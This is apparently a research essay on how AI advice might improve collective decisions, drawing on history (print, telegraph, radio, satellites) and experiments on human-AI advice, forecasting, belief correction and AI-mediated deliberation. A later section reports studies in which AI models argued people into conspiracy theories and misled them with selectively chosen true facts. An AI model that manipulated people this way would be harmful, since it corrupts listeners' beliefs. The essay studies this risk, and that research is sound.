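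A warning that is probably wrong may still deserve a response. If 14% of warnings are right, acting on all of them is worthwhile when the harm prevented by heeding a correct one is more than about seven times the burden of acting. If 62% are right, the harm prevented only has to be more than about 1.6 times that burden. Quietly moving some aircraft may be worthwhile even at 14%, while calling up a whole army may be worthwhile only at 62%.

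Several independent warnings can be much stronger evidence than one. If two analysts with the 14% record work independently and both warn of the same attack, the chance that they are right is about 72%. But if both rely on the same informant, the second warning adds almost nothing. Stalin thought that many of the warnings he received came from a single conspiracy, so he could discount them all. If governments relied on copies of the same AI model, the copies' warnings really would not be independent, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

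Officials would also need evidence that the false-alarm rate was that low. A system with a 5% rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 quiet cases without a false alarm, so a clean record of that length would be fairly convincing evidence of a lower rate. But if a new case came up every month, building that record would take five years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then. Testing a new model on old crises is quicker, but the model may have learned from its training data how they ended.

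### What more accurate advice could mend

Better analysis would probably have helped most in the United States in 2001. In July, an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that Bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools. In August, FBI agents in Minnesota arrested a suspicious flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui. By then, the CIA had known for months that at least one future hijacker had been in the country. An AI system that could read all these files might have turned a general fear into a specific lead. But the agencies often kept files from each other, so someone would first have had to give the system access.

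In 1973, an AI adviser could have asked what Sadat might gain from a war he didn't win. It could also have asked for the records of the secret taps instead of relying on Zeira's word, but only if Zeira's department had given it access. French analysts in 2022 might also have benefited from a system that reasoned from Putin's view of the costs instead of their own. These were factual mistakes by people who had good reason to want to be right.

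Accurate advice helps less when the recipient has other goals. The Bush administration had access to its own experts' doubts about Iraq's weapons. British officials knew from Cygnus that their pandemic plans were inadequate, but they lacked a strong enough reason to spend time and money on them. AI might do more for such officials by making preparation cheaper, much as cheap solar panels made climate policy easier. For example, it could help scientists design and test vaccines quickly.

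Officials' loyalty is a separate problem, because leaders seldom hear from analysts directly, and each official in between can soften a warning. An auditor who reviews the AI advice that ministers received would miss whatever their officials had held back. A democracy could therefore also send important AI assessments to several recipients at once, including a legislative committee, so that no single official like Golikov could suppress them.

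## What print, the telegraph, broadcasting and the internet did to collective decisions

Printing made it harder for any single official in Europe to bury information, much as sending a warning to several people does on a small scale. Inventions have made information cheaper and faster many times, and the results are a rough guide to what cheap advice from AI might do. Such inventions may help people learn more and trade better, give them more control over their rulers, and help their leaders judge better in a crisis. An invention can improve one of these outcomes while making another worse.

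### Knowledge and trade

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European movable-type press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compared 135 cities that had a press by 1500 with 360 that did not. It used population growth as a sign of prosperity, because deaths outnumbered births in these cities, so they grew only by attracting migrants.

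Cities with printing presses grew by 0.19 log points more than other cities between 1500 and 1600, after adjusting for differences such as size and access to the sea. This left them about 21% larger than they would otherwise have been. They had no clear advantage in the previous century. Dittmar's headline estimate is higher, at 60% faster growth than in similar cities.

Printers sold arithmetic textbooks to future merchants, and in 1494 one published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping. Most of the extra growth in cities with presses was in ports, where such skills paid best. Among other cities, those with a press grew only slightly faster than those without, and the difference could have been chance. This fits a mild version of the circularity objection, since print helped most where people already had a use for it. Economists who study whole economies instead of cities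 have found no effect of printing on productivity or income.

The transatlantic telegraph worked much faster. A New York merchant who bought cotton to sell in Liverpool had to guess the price it would fetch. Until July 1866, his news from Liverpool came by steamship and was about ten days old. The new cable cut that to little more than a day. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) compared daily prices in the two cities over 604 working days, half before the cable and half after. The average price gap fell by 35% and its variance by 93%, while exports from New York to Liverpool rose by 37%.

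The American Civil War had ended only in 1865, so the market might have been stabilizing anyway. Steinwender therefore also looked at shorter delays. The price gap varied more when bad weather held up the mail ships before the cable was in use, and later when the cable broke. She estimated the cable's benefit at 8% of the value of American cotton exports.

About three-quarters of that benefit came from the steadier price gap, because the waste from a gap grows with its square. A constant gap of 2 pence has a square of 4. A gap that switches between 0 and 4 pence has the same average, but its average square is 8, so it causes twice as much waste.

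The merchants were ideally placed to use better information. They knew what to do with a price and could act on it without having to persuade a cabinet. They kept the profit when they judged it well, and they learned of their mistakes within weeks.

### Print and the Reformation

The Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers and ordered indulgences, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade. Its critics then used printing against it. Martin Luther's writings sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, and literate people read short pamphlets aloud to those who could not read. The Church would have struggled to stop this, because printers worked in too many cities.

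Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. Printers chose where to settle, so simply comparing cities with and without a press could mislead. Rubin instead used each city's distance from Mainz, because only a small circle of printers knew how to cast metal type and presses spread outwards from Mainz. If distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through its chance of getting a press, comparing near and far cities isolates the effect of the press.

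Using this method, Rubin estimated that a press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. In a simple comparison, he found no clear effect in 1530 and only 9 points in 1560 and 11 in 1600. He explains that printers often settled where the Church was strong, which would hide much of the effect in such a comparison. In the version published in 2014, Rubin called 29 points the minimum for 1600.

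That is plausible, but the two methods give such different results that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Dittmar also used distance from Mainz and found that cities closer to it grew faster in the sixteenth century. Rubin found no such link in his set of cities. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, also doubt that Germany's experience with books generalizes to other countries.

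People disagree about whether the Reformation was a good collective decision. It made a powerful institution answer to its critics, but it also contributed to more than a century of religious wars. Dittmar suggests that these wars, which print helped stir up, may have offset some of print's economic benefits in Germany and the Netherlands.

### A manual for witch trials

Printing also spread expert advice that was disastrously wrong. In 1487, the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook for finding, questioning and convicting witches. Belief in witchcraft was old, and Church authorities had obstructed some of Kramer's campaigns. In the book, he told ordinary magistrates that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy, and he recommended using torture and hearsay evidence. The book carried a papal decree and an endorsement from theologians at Cologne. Between 1450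 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

In a sample of 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, about a quarter held a trial. The odds of a city's first trial were about 30% higher when the number of editions of the manual printed in the previous ten years was one standard deviation above average. A first trial was also more likely if nearby cities had recently held trials. But the manual may not have caused the trials. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that changed in the same decades could explain the link between editions and trials. Cities closer to the presses that printed the manual were also no more likely to hold trials.

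The book was learned, practical and well endorsed, all qualities that officials look for in advice. Nuremberg's city council was consulting it by 1489. Self-government did not reliably protect cities against such advice. Cities in the Hanseatic League, a network of trading towns run mostly by merchants, had 82% lower odds of starting trials, but the odds were much higher in the free and imperial cities, which also largely governed themselves.

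### Newspapers and radio

Newspapers have made some governments more responsive. In a 2002 paper, the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992. When harvests failed or floods destroyed crops, state governments provided more help where more people read newspapers. A 1% increase in circulation was associated with about 2.4% more public food distribution and 5.5% more spending on disaster relief. Newspapers in local languages mattered most, probably because they reported local disasters to the people who would vote on how the state had handled them.

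In 2010, James Snyder and David Strömberg found something similar in the United States. They compared congressional districts that matched a newspaper's circulation area with districts divided among several papers' areas. Where the match was good, papers wrote more about the local representatives and readers knew more about them. Those representatives were also more likely to testify at hearings and to vote against their party, and their districts received more federal money. The money helped those districts, but other taxpayers paid for it, so if voters in every district were better informed, they might only compete harder for the same budget.

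Radio in Germany had opposite effects within a few years, depending on who controlled it. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) compared places with better and worse reception and found that radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote from 1929 to 1932, when the Weimar government ran political broadcasts hostile to the Nazis. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the stations, and within five weeks radio was winning votes for him. Later Nazi broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had long been common, and they backfired where it had been rare.

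Radio was much easier to capture than print had been. A new government could take over a handful of stations in a day, whereas the Church had faced independent printers in scores of cities.

### The internet

Mobile internet seems to help people see their government's faults. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) used surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to compare regions that got 3G at different times. Approval of the government fell as coverage grew, but only where the state did not censor the internet. News of corruption, such as the leaked Panama Papers on offshore companies, also changed opinions more in regions with 3G.

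Voters who stop trusting a corrupt government are better informed, but it is harder to judge how well they have used that knowledge. In Europe, as 3G spread, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties gained nothing. The internet helped voters punish those in power, but there is little reason to think it helped them choose better replacements.

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) reviewed 496 studies of digital media and politics and found that digital media tended to go with more political participation and knowledge, but also with less trust, more populism and more polarisation. The benefits were clearer in autocracies and new democracies, while the harms were clearer in established democracies. Many of the studies were correlational, so they can't show that digital media caused the changes.

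Newer experiments suggest that how a platform selects posts matters, as well as whether people have access to the platform. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative opinions. Switching the algorithm off did not move people back, partly because they kept following the accounts it had shown them. In an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), about 1,250 users of X spent ten days with feeds that showed either fewer hostile political posts or more of them. Those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. These effects are modest, but they came from small changes to a single website over seven weeks or less.

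### Crises at the speed of the telegraph

Slow news can help start a war. In June 1812, the United States declared war on Britain two days after the British government had announced it would lift the trade restrictions that were one of the main American complaints. The news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. Faster news might have prevented the war, though the Americans had other grievances and went on fighting after they learned of the announcement.

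Delay can also give people time to calm down. In November 1861, an American warship stopped the *Trent*, a British mail steamer, and seized two Confederate envoys. The Atlantic cable of 1858 had failed after three weeks, so Britain's demand for the envoys' release reached Washington about six weeks after the seizure. By then Americans had largely stopped celebrating it, and Lincoln's government gave the envoys up. Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, studied both crises and found that as disputes moved faster, statesmen tended to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed them towards war.

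In July 1914, European governments exchanged hundreds of telegrams in the week before the First World War. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegram. On 29 July, Tsar Nicholas II and Kaiser Wilhelm II each appealed to the other for help in messages that crossed on the way. The tsar called off general mobilisation that evening but ordered it again the next day. The opinion essay *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (CircleID, 2014) argues that the two rulers' exchange created more confusion than understanding.

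The telegraph was only partly to blame for the outbreak of war in 1914. Some of the time pressure was deliberate, since Austria-Hungary spent more than three weeks preparing its ultimatum to Serbia and then allowed only 48 hours for a reply. According to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, all the great powers feared that a major war was bound to come at some point, and this fatalism lay behind most of their decisions. Leaders who believed that would have found reasons to fight even if they had communicated by letter, but the telegraph left less time for anyone to change their mind.

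### Satellites, the hotline and weather forecasts

Some information tools clearly improved decisions about war and disaster. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 intelligence agencies estimated the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles. President Johnson later said that earlier guesses had been far off and that the United States had been building things it did not need.

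Satellites then made arms treaties possible. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers and missile defences, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Each side checked with its own equipment, so neither had to believe the other's inspector. This is an important difference from an AI arms inspector built by one side, which the other side would have to trust. But the two governments could only limit what satellites could see. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, and both countries went on adding warheads.

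During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, official messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, and it opened that August. The hotline was a teleprinter, and its written messages gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. In the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an attack. The hotline was about as fast as the telegraph of 1914, but it ran directly between rivals who had already planned how to use it.

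Weather forecasts have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. But forecasts alone did not save many lives in Bangladesh. In November 1970, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there, although meteorologists had seen it coming. The country later built storm shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from village to village. A severe cyclone in 2007 killed about 3,400 people. The two storms differed, but not enough to explain such a large fall in deaths.

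Each of these tools had a narrow purpose, and users could check how well it worked. People can compare a forecast with the next day's weather, and the superpowers could photograph the same silos repeatedly. People had also decided in advance how to act on the information, such as by opening a shelter or lodging a complaint under a treaty. The internet gives people far more information than any of these tools, but nobody has decided in advance what a country should do with it.

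### From earlier media to AI

How soon AI helps will probably depend on whether institutions are already set up to use it. Cotton merchants benefited from the telegraph within days because exchanges, newsrooms and shipping lines were ready to use better price information. Cities with early printing presses acquired their first ones in 1476 on average, but they grew faster than other cities only after 1500, when schools and merchants had begun to use printed books. A bank that already acts on forecasts may be able to use a better AI model at once, but a court may need years because someone has to decide what counts as evidence and train the judges.

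Control of AI today looks more like control of radio than of print. A few companies run the most capable models, so a government that took over those companies could change what millions of assistants tell people, perhaps in an afternoon. Open-weight models are more like printing presses. An incumbent would find them harder to capture, but it is also harder to keep them from someone like Heinrich Kramer, who used print to promote witch-hunting.

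Governments may also reveal their plans by asking for advice. In January 1917, Germany secretly offered Mexico an alliance against the United States in a telegram that passed through Britain, where codebreakers read it. The message helped bring the United States into the war. A ministry that asks a foreign company's AI model how to survive a blockade gives the company, and perhaps the company's government, a good idea of what the ministry fears.

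AI differs from all these inventions because it can reason about what it transmits. The telegraph could only carry the tsar's and the kaiser's appeals, but an AI assistant could have noticed that they had crossed and suggested what each man should ask next. It could also have asked a magistrate what evidence he had that witches existed. But a model trained on the most respected books of 1500 might have recommended Kramer's manual. AI can also tailor an argument to each listener, which no broadcaster could do, and this may help correct mistakes or spread them.

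The largest difference is that AI can act. A telegraph could carry a mobilisation order, but a person had to write it and another had to obey. If governments allow their AI systems to respond directly to each other's moves, a crisis might be over before any official has read the first message. Governments could require a human decision at certain points, which would create a pause like the one the teleprinter gave the superpowers. But a government would be tempted to skip the pause first if it expected its rival to skip it.

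## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

A person who has to approve an AI system's decision may catch its mistakes but also overrule it when it is right. Psychologists have studied for decades how people use advice from other people, and hundreds of recent experiments have tested how people use advice from AI.

### How much weight people give to advice

In a typical experiment, a participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice measures how far the participant moved:

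**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose an official thinks a vaccine factory will take 200 days to build. An adviser says 300, and the official settles on 230. The official moved 30 of the 100 days toward the adviser's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if the official had ignored the adviser and 1 if the official had adopted the adviser's estimate.

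Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) asked people when various historical events had happened and found that they gave other people's answers too little weight. In such experiments, people commonly move only around 30% of the way from their own answer toward the adviser's. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's.

How much this costs them depends on the adviser. Suppose the person and the adviser make independent errors, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the person's average squared error is 1. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, then

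**average squared error of the final estimate = (1 − w)² + w² × the adviser's average squared error**

| Weight of advice | Adviser as accurate as the person | Adviser's typical error half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

With an equally accurate adviser, a weight of 0.3 is nearly as good as the ideal weight of 0.5. But the ideal weight for the better adviser is 0.8. Someone who gives that adviser a weight of only 0.3 does much better than they would alone, but worse than if they copied the adviser. So as AI improves, the usual caution leaves people further below the accuracy they could reach.

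People also treat algorithms differently from human advisers. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) let participants bet on either an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the person. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) gave participants advice without showing them any errors. Participants gave the same advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

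### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Based on the table above, we would expect this if people gave a good adviser too little weight.

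In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, while an AI system reached 73%. People who saw the AI's answers reached 69%, so they would have done better to accept every answer. When the task was identifying birds, people were more accurate than the AI, at 81% to 73%, and reached 90% with its help.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. This supports the circularity objection on a small scale, since the people who most needed the advice were the worst at recognising when it was right. But the advice also helped them more. People improved by 14 percentage points on the hotel reviews, where they needed it more, and by 9 on the birds.

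Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few of them used AI that generates text. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The margins of error are too wide to show that this shortfall has grown since 2024, but stronger models have clearly not removed it.

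AI agents chose the papers for the update and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so its results probably reflect last year's models more than the newest ones. The comparison is also demanding, because people often can't know beforehand whether they or the AI will do better.

Dividing the work between people and AI may help. In more than 95% of the systems in the earlier analysis, the AI advised on the whole decision and a person then made the final choice. In the update, results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. A foreign ministry might let AI search a draft treaty for loopholes while its diplomats judge what the other side would sign. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, although explanations had made no clear difference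 in the earlier analysis. Both findings are correlations, so other differences between the experiments may explain them.

### Forecasting

Forecasts are easier to judge than most advice because people can eventually check them against what happened. This also makes forecasting tools easier to improve, as Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. They instructed one assistant to follow good forecasting practice and another to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events usually happen. A control group had a weaker model that made no numerical predictions. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. When one unusual question was excluded, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the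 flawed one by 29%. Much of the improvement may have come from the information and discussion rather than the quality of the assistants' forecasts.

AI has since improved so much that it is now unclear what the human adds. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake its best forecasters by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had caught up with "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. On 5 September, an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

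*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. The July result means only that researchers could not distinguish AI's accuracy from that of skilled humans on one set of questions. But AI's strength is easy to understand, because in half an hour it can do research that would take the forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

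Forecasts this good could give institutions more time. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. On similar questions, a ministry that had relied on ordinary forecasters would gain about eight months of warning. In the timing calculation for the arms treaty, help that came six months late would instead have come two months early.

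That assumes AI can answer the questions a ministry would ask, which are often about what would happen if the ministry took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts told the blog's author that they thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions but expected it to improve gradually.

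Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about what a policy would cause. Suppose AI correctly predicts that countries which sign a treaty limiting AI training will slow down more than countries which don't. The countries that sign may be the ones that already wanted to slow down, and then the forecast would be little evidence of the treaty's own effect. Researchers also can't easily score an estimate of that effect, because they never see what the same country would have done without the treaty.

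### Correcting beliefs

If people change their minds when AI gives them good evidence, a society might agree on facts more easily. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether AI could change the minds of people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a short conversation and responded to that evidence. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

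Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In 2026, the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a coding error had added extra rows to the public data, and the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. The main result still looks sound. The researchers' corrected data leave 2,044 people in the main analyses and give much the same results. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the finding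 in two separate experiments.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on people giving machines special authority. In an experiment with 955 people, reported in *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, conversations with an AI also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

Conspiracy theories about recent events are a harder test because few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot could still weaken belief in conspiracy theories about these events. It was instructed to admit when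 there wasn't enough information to reach a conclusion, which an adviser in a crisis would also need to do.

### The same skill can mislead

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

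| Model | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The AI was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, except where the researchers told it to be accurate. In the first experiment, people rated its arguments more highly when it was misleading them, and their trust in AI rose more. Telling the AI to be accurate made it much less effective at misleading people, but some people still came to believe the theory more, because the AI could choose true facts that pointed to a false conclusion.

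In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human. Elite debaters, four of them former world champions, moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters had prepared for hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They were still less persuasive than the AI after practising against it.

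The AI seems to have won because it gave people more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which factual detail also had more effect than tailoring messages to the listener, although some studies disagree about tailoring.

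The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people who heard more falsehoods were barely more likely to think that their partner had lied. The same skill can therefore be used to correct people's beliefs or to manipulate them. A listener can't check dozens of claims during a conversation, so whether they end up with a truer belief depends mainly on what the AI was trying to do.

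Intent alignment doesn't solve this, because a model that promotes a conspiracy theory when told to is doing what its principal wants. The conspiracy researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief in them fell by 14 points. That kind of disobedience benefits society, but it relies on the developer to decide which claims are false.

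Some results suggest that truth has an advantage. In the conspiracy experiments, a conversation that corrected the AI's false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Arguments against a theory also changed what people said they would post online much more than arguments for it did, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is compatible with the two-month result for conspiracy theories, which involved a different subject and a shorter delay. The fading suggests that influence over the public may depend on who talks to people regularly, which favours whoever runs the assistants they use every day.

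### Advice when the stakes are real

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers who earned small sums and held no public office. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, each person had only £1 to give away. A conversation with AI increased the average donation to charity by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while professional fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence. A minister who changes a policy because of AI advice may lose an election or a career over it, and has party colleagues arguing against the change.

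The researchers also provided the AI, so participants didn't have to decide to seek advice, which a leader might never do. Most of the models were general assistants or were instructed to win an argument, whereas a good adviser would try to make its principal's judgement more accurate. Instructing a model to disagree with someone also provides little evidence about sycophancy.

A few studies come closer to real decisions, and their results differ on who benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, the workers solved about 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled and least experienced workers gained most, while the best gained little.

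Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the opposite in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either a standard business guide or an AI mentor based on GPT-4, and followed them for five months. The mentor had no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15 to 20%, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost around 10%. The weaker owners may have asked about harder problems or chosen badly among the mentor's suggestions.

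The threshold model of competence assumes that stronger societies make better use of AI. The Kenyan result fits that assumption, but the call-centre result doesn't. The results may differ because the AI gave different kinds of help. A support worker could send a suggested reply to a customer whose problem had come up many times before, but a shop owner had to judge whether a new idea would work in a particular town. If the same is true of governments, a badly run ministry might gain a lot from AI that helps its clerks process permits, but lose from AI that suggests reforms.

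## Experiments on groups that deliberate or negotiate with AI help

Even a well-run ministry can rarely carry out a reform until other people agree to it. Researchers have tested whether AI helps groups agree, first with volunteers discussing politics and later on a large social network and in small markets.

### The Habermas Machine

A mediator often meets each side of a dispute privately and then proposes something they might all accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained an AI system to do this for groups of about five people. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

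A group might discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model uses these paragraphs to write 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates. The system treats the predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and keeps the winner.
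4. The system repeats this to get several winners, and the people themselves rank those.
5. Each person privately criticises the top statement.
6. The system writes revised statements that respond to the criticisms, and the people vote again.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

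The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, a member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group liked. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs, so a professional diplomat might have done better.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points after AI mediation. One person joining the majority raises a group's score by 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to one person doing so in every five groups.

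Groups that only read each other's opinions did not become less divided. But opinions also converged when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the convergence probably came from mediation in general. The AI's main advantage is that it takes seconds and could in principle handle hundreds of people, although nobody in these experiments tried it with more than a handful at a time.

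The system's statements reflected the minority's views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of the average divided group, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority's view more often than away from it.

### Whether the agreements are good

A statement that everyone endorses can still be wrong. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so it may give an ill-informed group a fair and well-written summary of mistaken views. When Tessler and colleagues held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population, they left out the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Neither result shows whether the participants judged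 better than before.

The predicted votes may also be less accurate for some people than for others. Language models can misjudge people who write in non-standard English, and the simulated election would then miscount their preferences without anyone noticing.

Other critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, see the machine as an example of treating political problems as technical ones. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants never talk to each other. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* warns that too much automation removes the friction through which citizens learn to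 deliberate. This loss seems serious for a town council that could have met in person, but much smaller for a million people who would otherwise only have answered a poll.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because AI-mediated deliberation still requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This would save time, but people who send a representative may not change their own minds, and they might reject what their representatives agree on.

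### Notes that opponents both accept

The largest real test of AI help with agreement is on the social network X. Its Community Notes programme lets volunteers propose short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Simplified, the algorithm assumes that

**rating = rater's usual generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)**

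and looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. In practice, the viewpoints it finds closely match left and right in politics.

Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning volunteers rate two notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The left rates a partisan note 1.0 and the right rates it 0.2, while both rate a neutral note 0.8. The partisan note has the higher average, 0.92 to 0.80. But if the viewpoints are −1 and +1, and everyone is equally generous, the formula gives the partisan note a helpfulness of only 0.6, halfway between the two sides' ratings. The neutral note's helpfulness is still 0.8, so it ranks higher.

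X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025, but human raters still decide which ones appear. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X had shown 18.0% of the AI notes written by March 2026 and 8.9% of the human ones. This comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, because human volunteers may have chosen harder or more obscure posts.

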